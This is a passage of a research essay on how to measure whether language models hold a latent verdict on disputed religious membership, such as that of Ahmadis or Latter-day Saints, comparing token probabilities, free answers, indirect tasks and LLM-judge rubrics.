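In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction: 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, or odds of two to one. It does not change the 96% probability outside the pair, so that figure still has to appear beside the corrected one.

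The result also depends heavily on the baseline question. With a baseline of 80% instead of 60%, the same calculation gives a corrected share of 43%, which changes the apparent verdict from "Yes" to "No". *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that a supposedly content-free input can introduce its own bias. When a task asks whether one text supports another and both are replaced with "N/A", the model tends to answer "supports", presumably because the two texts match.

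"Are N/A Muslim?" has a similar weakness, since it still contains the word "Muslim" and a model might reasonably answer that N/A is not a religious group. An invented movement with a plausible name would be a better baseline. Subtracting the log-odds for the invented movement from the log-odds for Ahmadis would show how far the model's answer about Ahmadis differs from its answer about an unknown group. A researcher could repeat this with several invented names and publish the range.

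There is little direct evidence that such corrections help with yes/no questions. Holtzman and colleagues' method won or tied on most of their tests, but BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, was an exception. The correction lowered accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, from 58.5% to 53.5% and from 61.1% to 60.3%. It made no difference for a third size, and raised the largest model from 62.5% to 64.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the results to the difficulty of the questions, which is plausible for models of that period, but it means the test provides little evidence for or against the correction.

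### The case for reading probabilities

At a low temperature, a model that gives "Yes" 51% of the probability can answer as consistently as one that gives it 99%, but the probabilities themselves show the difference. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would also show it, but estimating a share near 50% to within three percentage points takes about a thousand replies. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that token probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear if someone repeated the query.

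In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) distinguish measuring a model's word probabilities directly from asking the model about language. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that has learned the pattern could still do badly on the second task, because that task also requires it to report what it has learned.

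Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families and tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two kinds of result also became less closely related as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities for strings of text correspond to its competence, or the knowledge it has, while its replies to prompts correspond to its performance, or how it uses that knowledge on a given occasion.

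Hu and Levy's distinction gives little support for treating P(Yes) as the layer beneath the reply. One of their own prompts asked "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and they classed that as prompting. The probability of "Yes" after "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" is also read after a question, so by their distinction it is closer to the method they criticise than to the one they recommend.

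A direct measurement would compare the probabilities of the sentences "Ahmadis are Muslims" and "Ahmadis are not Muslims" with no question before them. But Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models learn what people are likely to write, which differs from what people think is true. People may often write "Ahmadis are not Muslims" because they are arguing about it, and seldom write "Sunnis are Muslims" because hardly anyone needs to be told. Hu and Levy could also check their measurements against English grammar, which determines whether "is" or "are" is correct. Membership questions have no such standard, so nobody can show that the direct measurement is more accurate.

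Whether a language model's competence can be distinguished from its behaviour is disputed. Hu and Levy quote Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so more time would not correct its errors. If he is right, a model that answers poorly has no better-informed answer for the probabilities to reveal.

### When the first word and the written answer disagree

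Two studies from 2024 tested whether first-token probabilities predict what a model goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 multiple-choice questions on public issues from Pew surveys, with the options in ten different orders. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the text.

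The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest of three Llama 2 chat models, which has 7 billion parameters, and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch. The smallest model declined to answer up to 51.4% of the time, but one of the letters still had the highest probability among the options. Considerable disagreement remained after accounting for refusals. Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six.

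When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to show the required format, the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, compared with 32% under a strict instruction and no example. The model's written replies were spread much more evenly across the choices. A prompt about Ahmadis that began with a sample question and "Answer: Yes" could similarly skew the first-token result toward "Yes".

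The second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Because these questions have correct answers, the study could compare the accuracy of the two methods. The last two columns below show how much the answer varied when the order of the options changed, where 0 means the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Variation, first token | Variation, written answer |
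|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Mistral usually began its reply with the letter, and the two methods were almost equally good for it. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the ranking of letters at the first position had little to do with its reply. Reading a later token for Gemma and Llama helped slightly, but their written answers were still more stable. This suggests that researchers can use the outside probability as a check before generating any answers. If it is large, the share may not match the written answers.

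All these models are old, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about current ones. The closest recent follow-up, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), used ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families to produce 32 million simulated survey responses. It compared eight ways of getting an answer from a model, including three based on token probabilities, and measured how well each method's answers agreed when the options appeared as words or letters and in normal or reverse order. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

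For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Supplying the opening "My answer is" and reading the next token raised the score only to 0.32. Making the model generate one of the listed answers in a fixed format scored 0.74, and classifying a free answer scored 0.76. First-token probabilities therefore remained a weak method even with newer and larger models. However, Ahnert and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of particular Americans and Germans rather than give their own views, and they warn that the results may not extend to other uses.

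They also tried restricting the vocabulary to the listed answers before reading the first token. The largest models then scored 0.53, but the smallest fell from 0.34 to 0.07. Another drawback for our purposes is that restriction removes the other tokens and rescales what is left. For this reason, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) takes its probabilities from the unrestricted model. In the invented example, restriction would turn 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.75 and 0.25, and we would no longer see that 96% of the probability was on other tokens.

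None of these experiments asked about religious membership, but the same mismatch occurs whenever a model opens with "This is a disputed question", whatever the dispute is about. A researcher would still have to measure how often a particular model opens that way when asked about Ahmadis or Latter-day Saints.

### How tuning sharpens the probabilities

Probabilities are worth reading if they show how strongly a model leans towards an answer, but much of that gradation may be gone in instruction-tuned models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured the probabilities of the first meaningful token in replies to grade-school mathematics problems. The most probable token had an average probability of 0.995 in the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B and 0.974 in Qwen3.6-27B. The base version of the Gemma model spread its probability much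 more widely.

These strong preferences had little to do with whether the model solved the problem. When Kim and No made the tuned Gemma model start with its twentieth most likely opening, which had a probability of about three in ten million, it solved 96.63% of the problems, compared with 96.66% when it started with its most likely one. The same change lowered the base model's accuracy from 70% to 55%. The comparison doesn't identify which stage of tuning caused the difference.

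The mathematics answers opened with words such as "First" and "Let", which leave the answer open, while "Yes" gives most of the answer, so we can't conclude that the first word matters as little in a membership question. But if tuning produces an equally strong preference for opening with "The", "Yes" and "No" will share less than 1% of the probability, and their ratio will describe replies the model almost never gives.

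Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer Pew opinion questions as those people would. When they repeated the same question for the same respondent 50 times at temperature 1, in 57% of cases the model gave the same answer every time. In a simpler test, they told the model to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 trials.

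Raising the temperature hardly helps. A temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, and in some of these tests the leading answer was ahead by more than 14. Reducing log-odds of 14 to 0.85, which corresponds to odds of 70 to 30, takes a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2.

In experiments with smaller open models, Jang and colleagues traced much of this to instruction tuning. For OLMo 2, whose developers published the model at each stage, the gap between the requested and actual distributions grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of tuning. A gap of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Further training of a Qwen model on code, without instructions, did not widen the gap.

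The same models could often describe a distribution that their own answers failed to match. On 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it estimated the public's answers in one reply, and 0.46 when its answers as individual respondents were pooled. A model asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and still accurately describe how Muslims disagree about it. The 0.99 would then be a poor measure of how disputed the question is, or of how uncertain the model would appear in a longer answer.

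Still, it isn't always a fault for a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. Someone who asks for a verdict wants the model's judgment rather than a random draw, and a model with a firm latent verdict should give the same answer every time. But tuning can produce a probability near 1 whether or not the model has such a verdict, so the probability alone can no longer show whether it has one.

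### Reasoning models and closed models

When a model reasons before it answers, the first token after the prompt is the start of its reasoning, not its answer about membership. A researcher can turn the reasoning off, if the model allows it, or read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the reasoning ends. These are different measurements, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* rightly reports them separately.

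The probability of an answer word, when measured after the model's reasoning, depends on what the model has just written. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) gives an example in which a model first gave a wrong answer, "3", a probability of 4.9%. After writing that answer, the model gave it a probability of 97.7% when repeating it as the final answer. The second figure measures consistency with the earlier text more than confidence in the answer.

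The probability that describes the model as a whole is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(Yes) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(Yes, given that reasoning).

In a hypothetical example, the reasoning favours "Yes" in seven runs out of ten, after which "Yes" has a probability of 0.98. In the other three runs it favours "No", and "Yes" has a probability of 0.02. The average is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69. Any single run would give only 0.98 or 0.02, so the researcher has to sample many runs, which removes the main practical advantage of reading probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues, who read the first token after the reasoning, also found that token-probability methods were especially likely to give invalid answers with reasoning models.

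Companies can also withhold these probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped giving access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. According to *MORABLES* (2025), GPT-4o's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while those for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 returned none. Companies can change this access at any time, so researchers have to check the interface for each model.

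A list of 20 tokens may be enough for a multiple-choice exam, where the option letters are nearly always on it. It is less reliable for a membership question that a model tends to answer with an explanation, because "Yes" or "No" may be missing from the list. A missing word can't be more likely than the last one listed. For example, with invented numbers, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.03, "No" is missing and the twentieth token has 0.002, then "Yes" has at least 0.03 / 0.032, or about 94%, of the two words' combined probability. This bound covers only one spelling of "No". If several are missing, their combined probability could be larger. Where the interface returns no probabilities, the researcher has to sample replies and count them, which costs more but also provides the full text, including refusals.

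### A deeper layer or one more answer?

The probabilities of the answer words describe how the model would begin its answer to one particular prompt. They contain more information than any one reply. The strongest reason to consider them more fundamental than a reply is that the model computes them first and draws the reply from them. But if the wording, the order of the options or a hidden system prompt affects the reply, it does so by changing these probabilities.

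A high probability of "Yes" is not separate evidence from a forced "Yes" to the same prompt, because a program picks the forced answer according to those probabilities.

The share also doesn't show which way a refusing model leans. In the invented example, it would do so only if the 96% outside the pair would split the same way as the 4% inside it, and the two probabilities give no evidence of that.

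So the number is best treated as a more precise measurement of the model's answer to one prompt. Finding out what produces that answer would require studying the model's activations. The extra precision still helps when comparing prompts. In another invented example, "Yes" has a share of 99.9% when the question mentions "Ahmadis" and 95% when it mentions "the Ahmadiyya community", with almost no probability outside the pair. At a low temperature, the model would answer "Yes" to both every time, and a tally would show no difference. But the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" fall from 6.9 to 2.9, a drop of more than half, because of a change of name that should make no difference.

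## Free answers and the membership they take for granted

Even a precisely measured probability of "Yes" doesn't show which sense of "Muslim" the model used or whose view it gave. A free answer usually shows both, as do people's written answers. For example, *Are Ahmadiyya considered Muslims?*, a page on the Muslim website IslamiCity, argues first from self-identification and concludes that Ahmadis should be considered "Muslims who have likely misidentified the Mahdi". It labels this as the writers' own opinion and adds the traditional formula that God knows best.

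A forced-choice question would reduce all of this to "Yes". Iqbal, the Ahmadi missionary, would also answer "Yes", but he would reject the claim that his community has misidentified the Mahdi.

### What the wording takes for granted

In a free answer, we can check which claims the model states as fact and which it attributes to somebody. "Ahmadis are Muslims, although Pakistan's constitution says otherwise" states their membership as fact and attributes the denial to the constitution. "Ahmadis are not Muslims, although they call themselves Muslims" presents their membership only as their own claim. The order in which a reply introduces different senses of "Muslim" is weaker evidence, because a reply that opens with self-identification may still end with a doctrinal conclusion.

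Wording can also place a group inside or outside a religion without explicitly saying whether the group belongs to it. Linguists call content that a sentence takes for granted a presupposition. A presupposition usually remains when we negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Ahmadi Muslims built this hall", "Ahmadi Muslims did not build this hall" and "Did Ahmadi Muslims build this hall?" all treat Ahmadis as Muslims.

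The phrases below are invented, but each is the kind of thing a model might write.

| Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Ahmadi Muslims" | Ahmadis are inside Islam |
| "Ahmadis and other Muslims" | Ahmadis are inside Islam |
| "Muslims and Ahmadis" | Ahmadis are outside Islam, unless the writer is only naming a majority and a minority |
| "A sect that considers itself Muslim" | The claim belongs to the Ahmadis, and the writer may doubt it |
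| "Ahmadis, whom Pakistan's constitution defines as non-Muslim" | Pakistani law excludes them, and the writer takes no side |

The phrase "a sect that considers itself Muslim" is as true of Sunnis as of Ahmadis, but it hints at doubt because people rarely use it for a group whose membership they accept. To judge how much it means in a model's answer, we have to compare how the same model describes other groups in similar sentences. If it writes "Shia Muslims" but "Ahmadis, who consider themselves Muslim", the difference is some evidence of its working default, meaning what it assumes about membership when the question doesn't ask.

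### Tasks that don't ask for a verdict

"Are Ahmadis Muslim?" is a direct question about membership even when the model can answer freely. A model tuned to be careful with such questions may give a balanced answer and then treat Ahmadis as Muslims, or as non-Muslims, in everything else it writes. Indirect tasks can reveal this because membership affects the result but isn't the subject.

For example, a researcher could ask for the first Muslim to win a Nobel Prize in one of the sciences. Abdus Salam, a Pakistani Ahmadi, shared the physics prize in 1979, and Ahmed Zewail, an Egyptian, won the chemistry prize in 1999. A model that names Salam has counted an Ahmadi as a Muslim, while one that names Zewail may have excluded Salam. However, many published texts already describe Salam as the first Muslim laureate in science, so a model could repeat the phrase from memory, and we would learn little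 from its answer about how it treats Ahmadis in general.

Answers that describe a country's Muslims have a similar weakness. Pakistan's census counts Ahmadis separately from Muslims, so a model that repeats the official percentage is using Pakistan's legal definition, perhaps only because that number was the easiest to find. The same model might include Ahmadis when it describes the Muslims of Britain.

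A researcher can also ask for a list of the branches of Islam, but omissions are hard to interpret because a short list may leave out every small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 lists mention Ahmadis. If 35 mention Ibadis, a small branch found mainly in Oman, the omissions of Ahmadis probably have more to do with size than with membership. If 90 mention Ibadis, size is a much less convincing explanation. Lists that do mention Ahmadis may place them beside Sunnis and Shias or under a heading such as "Disputed groups".

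Researchers can avoid the problem of memorised facts by asking about invented people. They could describe five employees, one Sunni, one Shia, one Ahmadi, one Sikh and one Catholic, and ask for a calendar of religious holidays that groups the staff by religion. The model might put the Ahmadi with the Sunni and the Shia, under a separate heading or under "Muslim (Ahmadi)". It could also list all five separately, which would leave unclear whether it counts the Ahmadi as a Muslim. The prompt should say "Ahmadi" rather than "Ahmadi Muslim", since a model may copy the label.

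A holiday calendar makes self-identification a natural basis for the model's answer, so other tasks are needed to support the result. If the model counts Ahmadis as Muslims in the calendar and also when it lists branches and describes Britain, the default is fairly general. The model may still have learned it from reference works that follow an editorial rule, such as describing people as they describe themselves. If so, we would expect the model to treat Latter-day Saints as Christians in the same kinds of task.

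The experiments described below concern political opinions and advice about changing religion, and none used tasks of this kind. They can show how free answers differ from forced ones and how to score them.

### Opposite positions in two formats

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the propositions to two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, as multiple-choice questions and as writing tasks. In one writing task, the model had to write a blog post giving its opinion on the proposition. Each format had ten versions with slightly different wording.

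GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most writing tasks, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition, though we would expect at least a few such changes from random variation alone. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement. Röttger and colleagues also mention a general tendency to disagree in the written answers. In either case, the format seems to have affected the models' positions as well as how they expressed them.

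The instructions for each writing task required the model to take a clear stance "by either agreeing or disagreeing", so the tasks were less free than they look. The study therefore compares two ways of requiring a verdict, and the models still gave opposite verdicts in the two formats on about a third of the propositions. Both models are now old, and two are too few to predict the rate in others. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that answers "Yes" about Ahmadis would defend that answer in an essay.

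In a more recent comparison, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten disputed political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models answered some questions on a five-point scale and others in free text, which three judge models scored on the same scale. For the seven models with openly available weights, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases.

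Part of the remaining 29.4% probably comes from scoring errors. Human raters checked 200 free answers and put 80.5% of them on the same side as the three judges' median score. If the humans were right and a model took the same position in both formats, about a fifth of the pairs would still appear to disagree. The comparison is rough because the checked answers and the matched cases were different samples, but it suggests that scoring errors could explain much of the mismatch.

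The study mainly tested whether models adopt the political position implied by a question, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call ideological mimicry. In one test, they changed only a contested term, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The seven open models switched sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The three closed models did so in 7.3% and 1.2%, respectively.

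When the question included a political assumption, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services, eight of the ten models shifted further in free text than in multiple choice. The researchers warn that the two formats involve different tasks, so we can't attribute the difference to format alone. A free answer also has more room to discuss and accept an assumption, which a judge may count as a political stance.

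The same could happen with a membership question. Someone who asks "Since Ahmadis recite the same profession of faith as other Muslims, are they Muslim?" has supplied one side's argument, and a free answer may build on it. The effect could be larger or smaller than in politics, depending on what the model has learned about the group. A researcher who wants to find the model's default answer would have to leave such arguments out, just as the holiday task leaves out the label "Muslim".

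### Scoring advice about conversion

The best example of scoring free text about religion is *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a short message in which a user has belonged to one religion for life, now feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. They used 14 religious groups, counting atheists and agnostics, and asked 20 models about a change from each group to every other. This gave 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 replies.

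GPT 5.4 then acted as the judge and rated each reply from 1, for strong discouragement, to 7, for strong encouragement. For each religion r, the researchers calculated J, the average rating when the user wanted to join it, and L, the average when the user wanted to leave it. Their measure of preference is

Δ(r) = J(r) − L(r).

A hypothetical religion with averages of J = 5 and L = 3 has a preference of J − L = +2. If the model became one point more encouraging about every change, both averages would rise by one and the preference would stay at +2. The subtraction removes a general tendency to encourage change, much as asking a question and its negation can remove a bias towards "Yes".

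Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the 20 models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Every model was more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and more supportive of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them. The odds of a model supporting a user who wanted to join were 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds of supporting a user who wanted to leave were 58% higher.

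The averages also hide large disagreements between models. Buddhism's average was nearly even, but Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 strongly disfavoured it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. In a smaller test with three models and four religions, changing the user's message moved the scores somewhat but left the religions in roughly the same positions.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports these results as positive and negative "bias". Israelsen and colleagues decline to call them bias, because religions differ in how much they demand of members and how open they are to converts. For example, a reply about Jehovah's Witnesses may score lower because it warns about shunning, a real harm the user could face. This caution seems right, and it applies equally to a model that reports a dispute over Ahmadis but not over Sunnis.

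#### Membership in the published replies

A model can encourage someone to join a church without taking a view on whether its members are Christian. But the replies that the researchers published in full also contain hints of membership, which the seven-point scale doesn't record.

GPT 5.4 told a Protestant who was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that joining them "would not just be changing churches". It listed their differences from "historic Protestant Christianity", including their rejection of the Trinity, and suggested reading "mainstream Christian critiques". These phrases don't show whether the model counts Jehovah's Witnesses as Christians, because a group can differ from historic Protestantism and from the mainstream and still be Christian. To find out, a researcher would need a task whose answer depends on whether they are included, such as counting the Christians in a town.

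Two replies to an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints differ in whose view they present as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the church's "truth claims" and recommended talking to former members as well as devoted ones. DeepSeek v3.1 answered as if it were a member, writing "we believe in continuing revelation" and suggesting that the user's interest might come from the Holy Spirit. The judge gave Claude's reply a 3 and DeepSeek's a 7. Neither reply addressed whether Latter-day Saints are Christian. Even if DeepSeek's had, the answer would be hard to interpret, because a reply written in a member's voice might reflect the church's view rather than the model's usual classification.

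A researcher who adapted this design to membership would therefore need more than a single score for each reply. They would need to record any verdict the model gives, the sense of membership the verdict relies on, and whether the model states it as fact or attributes it to somebody.

### How the coding can create a result

#### The judge's own leanings

GPT 5.4 was both the judge and one of the 20 models under test. Israelsen and colleagues compared six candidate judges and chose GPT 5.4 partly because its ratings were closest to those of the others. This is a sensible way to avoid an eccentric judge, but it can't detect a bias that all six share, such as rating a warning about Jehovah's Witnesses as milder than the same warning about Catholics.

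To check the judge's ratings, six people from the research group rated 28 replies, four for each point on the scale. Their ratings agreed closely with one another, and 88% of paired human and judge ratings were within one point. These results are encouraging, but the sample is too small to show whether the judge treats a particular religion differently. Each reply involves two of the 14 religions, so each religion appears only about four times on average.

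The check found a problem with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose replies the judge rated 0.8 points higher than the humans did. The paper then contradicts this by saying that humans saw Gemini's talk of combining beliefs as strong encouragement, while the judge tended to see it as discouragement. The published scores support the finding that the judge rated Gemini higher. On a Buddhist's move to agnosticism, for instance, the humans gave Gemini's reply an average of 4.7 and the judge gave it a 6.

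Israelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that they described the task to the judge as detecting bias and that the human raters had bias in mind. Both may therefore have looked for bias in replies that an ordinary user would find unremarkable.

We can test a judge of membership answers by changing only the group's name. For example, we could give the judge the reply "They call themselves Muslims, and many scholars classify them that way", first as an answer about Ahmadis and then as an answer about Ibadis. If the judge marks the reply as reporting disagreement for Ahmadis but as a "yes" for Ibadis, it is using its own knowledge of the dispute to fill in what the reply left out.

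#### Categories that are too narrow

Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the written answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". On a sample of 200 that people had also sorted, it was right at least 99% of the time. Such accuracy is easier to reach when the prompt demands a clear stance, and only 5% of the sample belonged under "neither", which combined refusals with answers that argued for both sides. If a question about Ahmadis didn't demand a stance, "neither" might contain most of the replies, including the most informative ones.

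Averaging scores on a five-point scale can also hide contradictions between a model's answers. In an invented example, two answers firmly include Ahmadis and score 5, two firmly exclude them and score 1, and one reports the disagreement and scores 3. The average is 3, the same as for a model that reports the disagreement every time.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a contested term reversed between 7.8% and 20.5% of the open models' free answers, depending on which of three judges scored them. The models shifted towards the wording of the question under all three judges, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than the rate of reversal.

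The judges also agreed less often about the closed models. Any two judges put the open models' answers in the same category (against, neutral or in favour) 70% to 78% of the time, but agreed on the closed models' answers only 40% to 58% of the time. Judges choosing at random, with each category equally likely, would agree 33% of the time. The human check covered only the open models, so we can't tell which judge was closest to a human reading of the closed ones. This is unfortunate for membership questions, because the public mostly uses closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

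#### Stock hedging

Models often add a disclaimer that doesn't show whether the answer takes a side. Röttger and colleagues also gave ten models the multiple-choice questions without any instruction to choose, and examined 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95 of them, the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. But 22 of the 100 argued for one side, 63 presented both, and only six refused to answer. Someone who relied on the disclaimer would count nearly all of these replies as neutral, including most of the 22 that argued for one side.

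IslamiCity's writers add "God knows best" to their verdict. This is a conventional formula for expressing humility in Islamic writing, but a judge model might classify it as indecision. One way to check is to have the judge score each reply twice, once as written and once without the disclaimer or formula. A person should read any reply whose two scores differ.

### Rubrics that already contain a verdict

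A rubric is the set of instructions and categories a judge uses. It can determine who counts as a member of a religion before the model writes anything, even when the rubric's designers were thinking about something else.

Israelsen and colleagues sort their 14 groups into categories. They list Catholics, Evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants under "Christian", and Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and the Bahá'í Faith under "Minority religions". They say they left out Eastern Orthodox Christians and historically Black Protestant churches to avoid giving too much weight to Christian denominations. Their list has three Christian groups, but it would have five if they counted Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as Christian.

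The study's authors probably consider Latter-day Saints Christian. Most of them work at Brigham Young University, which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns. The university leads the consortium behind the study, and according to BYU, Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, gave the keynote at the meeting where the consortium was announced. In *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech from the previous year, Gong (2025) called his church "a worldwide Christian faith". "Minority" most likely refers to size, and a group can be both small and Christian. Still, the table has the same effect as the Pentagon's first list of codes, which made groups without the Christian label look non-Christian.

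The categories don't affect the main scores, because the researchers calculated those separately for each religion. But anyone who used the table to average the results for Christians would leave out the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom every model disfavoured. This would make the treatment of Christians look better than it would with them included.

By contrast, the *Deep Dive Report* (2025) tests whether models can represent "different Christian traditions" and lists Latter-day Saints alongside Catholics, Orthodox Christians and two groups of Protestants. It is a less substantial source than the conversion study, but it shows how easily a heading can imply that Latter-day Saints are or are not Christian.

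#### A consensus among whom?

In other tests, the judge also scores the assumption about membership. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) had judge models score 20 models' answers to the same questions under a general rubric and a Christian one. The questions covered topics such as health, money, purpose and faith. The average score fell from 78 out of 100 under the general rubric to 61 under the Christian one, and from 79 to 48 for questions about faith. The researchers attribute the fall to the difference between the two standards.

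To avoid taking sides among churches, they left out doctrines without a wide Christian consensus, such as those on church government, the sacraments and the details of the end times. They kept the Trinity, and their definition of "Christian" rests on the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief, and on its confession of "the triune God". But the Trinity has a wide consensus only if we first leave out the groups that reject it, or count them as too small to matter. Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses both reject the creed's doctrine, so on this definition they don't count towards the consensus.

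The definition excludes non-Trinitarian groups, but the practical effect may be small because most of the scoring probably doesn't exclude them. Skytland and colleagues' judges look for ideas such as human dignity, love of God and neighbour, repentance and stewardship, all of which a Latter-day Saint could accept. A model doesn't have to affirm any doctrine. One of their examples of a good reply, which a Latter-day Saint could have written, advises a user to forgive a friend, cites the New Testament and recommends prayer.

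#### When reporting a disagreement counts as a mistake

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) includes doctrine in its scoring. Its benchmark has 120 scenarios in which a user asks about Christian belief or needs pastoral help, and the doctrinal ones are sorted into three levels. Primary doctrine includes the Trinity and the resurrection, secondary doctrine includes disagreements over baptism and the sacraments, and tertiary doctrine includes less certain matters such as the details of the millennium.

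The level changes what counts as a good answer. On baptism, a model gains points for describing the different views fairly and loses points for hiding the disagreement. On the Trinity, it loses points for treating the doctrine as one of many equally valid views. An answer that denies "creedal orthodoxy" can't score more than 49 out of 100, however good the rest is, and Chao counts anything below 50 as a failure.

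Chao doesn't mention Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses or any other non-Trinitarian group, so we can't say how his judges would treat a question about them. But the rubric is likely to cause problems when an answer mentions such a group. In one published scenario, a user finds three gods easier to explain than the Trinity and asks if a Christian may think of God that way. Suppose a model replies that most Christians reject this, but that Latter-day Saints, who are also Christians, believe the three are distinct beings united in purpose. A judge could reasonably mark it down for presenting the Trinity as optional. The model would then lose points for counting Latter-day Saints as Christians, which the user hadn't asked about.

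Chao's attempt to check the judges has the same limitation. He had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic, an Eastern Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian, and a Pentecostal minister from the Assemblies of God. The original judges gave a higher score than this simulated panel in 92.3% of comparisons. The typical gap was largest on primary doctrine, at about 13 points.

Chao concludes that the original judges were too lenient. That may be true by the standards of these five traditions, but all five accept the Trinity. A panel that included a Latter-day Saint or a Jehovah's Witness might have found the judges too strict on the same answers. One model played all five reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among real people would be. Chao says he plans to recruit three to five ordained ministers, theologians or chaplains for a human check.

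None of this makes Chao's benchmark unfair for its stated purpose. He describes it as Protestant in design and says its categories aren't neutral. A Trinitarian church that wants a chatbot to teach its doctrine has good reason to penalise answers that treat the Trinity as optional. But the scores aren't evidence of whether a model is right about who is a Christian.

Anyone who wants to use a rubric for membership questions can test it before scoring any models by applying it to three accurate, courteous replies to "Are Latter-day Saints Christian?". The first reply says yes on grounds of self-identification, the second says no on grounds of the creeds, and the third reports the disagreement. If the rubric fails any of them, it already contains a verdict on the question, and a model's score will partly measure whether its answer matches that verdict.

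## Reading the formats together

Each format leaves open an explanation that another format can test, so a researcher looking for a latent verdict has to use several formats on the same model. In the combined test below, the researcher asks about several groups, using opposite wordings, every format, several languages and different users. Nobody seems to have run this test on religious membership, but researchers have tried most of its parts in experiments on politics, culture and human rights.

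### The groups and the controls

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Sunnis, as undisputed Muslims | The model denies or hedges about every group |
| Hindus, as undisputed non-Muslims | The model affirms every group |
| Druze | The model includes any group with historical roots in Islam |
| An invented sect | The model gives the same answer about a group it knows nothing about |
| Opposite wordings and both orders of the options | The model favours a word or a position |
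| Free answers and indirect tasks | The verdict appears only under pressure to choose |
| A user with no stake in the dispute | Any personal detail changes the answer |

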